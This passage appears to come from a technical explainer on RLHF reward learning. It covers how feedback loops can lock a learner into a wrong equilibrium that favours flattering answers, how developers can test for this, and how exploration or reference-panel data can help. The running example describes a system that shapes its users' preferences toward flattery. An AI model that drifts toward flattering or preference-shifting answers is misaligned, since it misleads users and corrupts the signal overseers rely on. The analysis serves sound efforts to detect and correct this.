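Training again from a different starting value can reveal a second stable point. In the 70/30 version of the user-retention example, a learner that starts at −0.2 settles at 0.99 and one that starts at −0.5 settles at −0.96, so at least one is wrong. Agreement between restarts proves less, because they may all have started in the same basin. If the correct basin covers a tenth of the starting values, ten random restarts have a 35% chance of all missing it, and it takes 29 restarts to bring that chance below 5%.

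Retraining with a new random seed isn't enough to escape a wrong equilibrium. The seed changes the sampled answers and the order of the data, but RLHF runs usually begin from the same fine-tuned model, so with small update steps they tend to reach the same equilibrium again. Resetting the weights also doesn't bring back users who have left or change those who have grown used to flattery, so the users have to start afresh too.

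A less demanding test is to displace the estimate, for instance by briefly training the reward model on artificial labels, and then resume normal training to see whether the estimate returns. Suppose developers move it from −1.86 to −1.36. With a step size of 0.01, the average path covers two-thirds of the distance back in roughly 1,200 votes. A learner whose steps have become too small would stay near −1.36, as would one that no longer receives informative votes. The test can therefore distinguish a stable point from stalled learning, but not a wrong stable point from a right one. Only a displacement past the boundary at −0.59 would send this learner to the other stable point, and developers don't know in advance where the boundary is.

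### Comparisons the system didn't shape

Developers can also keep a fixed set of answer pairs to test the reward model, including answers the current policy no longer gives. In the earlier example of a reward model that can only represent a straight line, the reward model predicts that the ideal answer would beat the policy's answer in 11% of comparisons, while people following the Bradley-Terry model would choose the ideal answer 87% of the time. A few dozen votes on this pair would expose the error, but developers would have to think of including it.

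Testing the learner's predictions on people who have never used the system can help detect a wrong equilibrium. When its estimated gap is −1.86, the learner predicts that 13% of people will choose the plain answer. If that prediction held for non-users, the chance that at least five out of ten would choose the plain answer is 0.6%. If the true gap were 1, the chance would be 97%. A difference between users and non-users wouldn't prove that the system's influence caused it, because people who avoid a product may differ from its users in other ways. It also wouldn't settle whose preferences should count if the users have sincerely changed their minds.

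Other checks measure how much the learner could have learned from the data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the coverage condition for linear rewards to nonlinear ones. They build a matrix from the gradients of the reward gaps. They prove that, for a suitably restricted set of weights, the error shrinks to zero if the matrix's smallest eigenvalue stays positive and the model can represent the true reward. That eigenvalue is zero whenever the model has more weights than there are comparisons in the data, so the test is hard for a large neural network to pass.

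*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effective dimension of the comparisons, which is high when they vary about equally in many directions. It gives 73% of the maximum for ordinary online training and 81% for its own method. These figures can't be right under the paper's definition, because it also reports that ten of the 512 directions held 69% of the variation in ordinary training and 59% with its own method. That would limit the effective dimension to about 4% and 6% of the maximum. Even a correct figure wouldn't show whether the neglected directions contain anything people want.

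### Forced exploration

If an error survives because the learner has stopped testing an answer, the simplest remedy is to keep testing it on a schedule. Let e(n) be the chance that pair number n is informative, and let the step size be 1/n. The total movement available to the learner is then, on average, at most

sum of e(n) / n.

This sum has to grow without limit, or the estimate may stop short of the truth.

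- With e(n) = 1/n, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds 1.65. Informative pairs keep arriving forever, but the steps have become too small by the time they do.
- With e(n) = 1/ln n, the sum grows roughly as ln(ln n), which has no limit.

The second schedule works only in theory, because an estimate that starts at 0 needs a total of about 10.9 to reach 0.9, and reaching that total takes a number of pairs with thousands of digits.

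Most of this delay is avoidable. If the step size shrinks only when an informative vote arrives, the learner needs about 30,000 such votes, which arrive within about 350,000 pairs under the 1/ln n schedule. A constant step size also helps. In the earlier example, with a step size of 0.01 and a policy that rarely gives plain answers, the average path from −2 to 0 took about 65,000 pairs. Making 5% of pairs contain one answer of each kind cuts that to under 10,000.

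Forced exploration doesn't help at −1.86, because every vote there already compares a plain response with a flattering one. The learner gets plenty of informative comparisons, but they come from people whose choices it has shifted.

### Optimistic exploration

A fixed schedule keeps spending comparisons on answers that are almost certainly bad. Optimistic methods instead favour answers that could still turn out to be the best. In value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), Cen and colleagues choose the reward model that minimises

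(negative log-likelihood of the votes) − α × (highest regularised reward achievable if the model were right).

The regularised reward includes the usual KL penalty, and α sets the strength of the optimism. Adding a constant to every reward would raise the second term without changing any prediction, so VPO requires the average reward under a fixed "calibration" policy to be zero.

Suppose calibration fixes the reward for flattering answers at 0, the reward for plain answers can lie between −3 and 3, and the reference policy gives both equally often. All n votes so far have gone against plain answers. Ordinary fitting would set their reward to −3. Setting it to 3 instead lowers the log-likelihood by 3n but raises the achievable reward by 3, which adds 3α to the objective. The learner therefore keeps favouring plain answers until n exceeds α. If α is 5, it still favours them after one unlucky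 vote.

For rewards that are linear in d known features, Cen and colleagues prove that the total shortfall over T rounds is at most of order

e^(2C + C/β) × √(κdT),

where C limits the size of the weights and κ is the largest ratio between the calibration and reference policies' probabilities. The average shortfall per round thus tends to zero. The proof assumes the Bradley-Terry model and exact optimisation. The constant can also be enormous. With C = 1, the exponential factor is about 400 at β = 0.25 but 3.6 billion at β = 0.05, and the bound then says nothing useful before roughly 10^19 rounds.

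*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that this exponential dependence comes from VPO itself, not just from the proof. VPO draws both answers in a pair from its current policy. In the example above, with β = 0.25, an optimistic estimate of 3 makes the policy almost always give plain answers, so only about one pair in 81,000 contains both kinds. If plain answers are actually worse, the learner can keep overestimating them for a very long time.

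The formal example has one good answer and two bad ones, and the calibration policy mostly gives the good one. With probability at least 16%, VPO stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for e^(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the largest reward the model allows. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is more than 240 million rounds.

*Exploratory preference optimisation* (XPO) pairs an answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy. It also lowers the probability of answers the reference policy gives, which pushes the policy towards less familiar ones. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that some such mechanism is necessary. With two answers and a reference policy that rarely gives the better one, ordinary online training can stay at least 1/8 below the optimum for e^(1/(8β))/2 rounds. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

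XPO's guarantee avoids this exponential dependence on 1/β. It requires that the policy class contain the optimal policy and that its policies not differ too much from the reference or from one another. It also assumes that training finds the global minimum of the objective. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this objective is non-convex, so XPO could still get stuck in practice.

Comparing everything with a fixed reference policy works poorly if the reference nearly always gives a terrible answer, because two good answers then both win almost every comparison and the votes don't show which is better. Li and Yan propose comparing the current policy with the previous one instead. Their bound on the shortfall has no exponential factor, but it applies only to a finite list of answers to a single prompt.

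Two other results seem to make optimism unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the total shortfall grows only as log T when the policy simply optimises the current reward estimate and half of the answers come from the reference policy. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves that the total loss from picking the top-ranked answer stays bounded if every candidate reward model has a single best answer by a clear margin.

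Both proofs rely on a fixed KL penalty keeping some probability on every answer the reference policy can give. For rewards between 0 and 1, training under this penalty can lower an answer's probability by a factor of at most e^(1/β), and the bound by Wu and colleagues contains that factor. The factor is 55 at β = 0.25 and about 10^43 at β = 0.01, so these results are compatible with the long delays that Xie and colleagues found. Deliberate exploration is less important when the penalty is strong, but the delay can be extremely long when it is weak.

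### Results with language models

Optimistic exploration has brought modest and uneven gains in experiments. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) trained two language models for three rounds with several methods, using a reward model in place of human judges. The table shows the share of comparisons each method won against the starting model. GEB is their own optimistic method, in three versions, and SELM is another optimistic method.

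| Method | Mistral | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

Each of the three older methods beat DPO on one model and lost to it on the other. Li and colleagues also prove that a bonus like VPO's has no effect on the policy under a KL penalty. But the formula in their proof leaves out the calibration condition, and they accept that VPO as implemented encourages exploration.

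Exploration helped more when good answers were rare. Li and colleagues trained only on mathematics problems that their reference model had failed to solve in two tries. Averaged over three test sets, the model trained with DPO solved 57% of problems at least once in 16 tries, and the models trained with versions of GEB solved 62–63%.

Zhang and colleagues give a pair of answers a larger bonus if the two differ in a direction that few earlier comparisons covered. With a standard setting, 99 comparisons along one direction cut the bonus there to a tenth of its initial size. After three rounds, their method won 74.1% of comparisons on prompts like those in training, compared with 72.5% for DPO. But the version they ran computes the bonus only on pairs already in the log, so it can't directly reward answers that haven't been sampled.

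These experiments show that exploration can improve training, but none of them started from a known wrong equilibrium, so they don't directly test whether exploration gets a learner out of one. Exploration may also stop early. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration (2025)* reduces the weight on the exploration bonus to zero by the third and last round, both for its own method and for XPO.

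### Mixing in reference data

When the wrong people supply the data, developers can add comparisons from a fixed panel. In the 70/30 retention example with s = 5, suppose that a fraction m of all comparisons comes from a panel that keeps the original split. The learner then rests where

σ(θ) = 0.269 + 0.462 × [(1 − m) × σ(0.85 + 5θ) + 0.7 × m].

The 0.85 makes the users' split 70/30 at θ = 0. Solving the equation for different values of m gives:

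| Share from the panel | Wrong stable estimate | Other stable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10% | −0.73 | 0.92 |
| 15% | none | 0.89 |
| 50% | none | 0.65 |
| 100% | none | 0.37 |

The wrong equilibrium disappears once the panel supplies just over 14% of comparisons. If the product attracts both groups equally at θ = 0, even though 70% of the people it should serve want more detail, the 0.85 drops out of the equation and the threshold rises to about 30%.

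Just above the threshold, the learner moves away slowly from where the equilibrium used to be, because the average update there is still tiny. With a step size of 0.01, the average path from −0.96 to 0 takes about 9,000 votes at a 15% share and about 1,700 at a 30% share. Both figures assume that users return as soon as the product suits them again.

The remedy has to match the cause. Mixing in reference data will fix a representation that gives neglected answers too little weight only if the mix meets something like the replay condition described earlier. Extragradient updates address rotation between learners, and the parameter-steering correction addresses policy updates that omit the policy's effect on the reward model.

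### What exploration costs and what it can't find

Exploration means showing people answers that the system predicts will be worse. Once the plain-or-flattering learner has found the true gap, it gives plain answers 98% of the time, and 3.6% of pairs contain a flattering one. Forcing 5% of pairs to contain both kinds raises that to 8.4%. The increase is permanent unless the developers reduce exploration, which slows the correction of later errors. A bad medical answer does more harm than a little flattery, so some experiments should use paid raters instead of users, though raters' preferences may differ from users'.

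Too much exploration can also make the policy worse. When Zhang and colleagues doubled their preferred exploration weight, the policy's win rate on general prompts fell from 92.8% to 89.6%, slightly below the rate with a tenth of that weight. In Cen and colleagues' experiments on bandits (simple simulated choice problems), VPO did slightly worse than ordinary fitting for the first 100 rounds, then overtook it.

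None of these methods can detect a bias that all raters share. Detecting one requires a standard other than the votes. Suppose the better answer's true advantage over a flattering one is 1, but every rater overvalues flattery by 1.5. The votes then imply an advantage of −0.5. Restarted runs all converge to that value, a displaced estimate returns to it, people who have never used the system vote the same way, and more exploration only makes the wrong estimate more precise.
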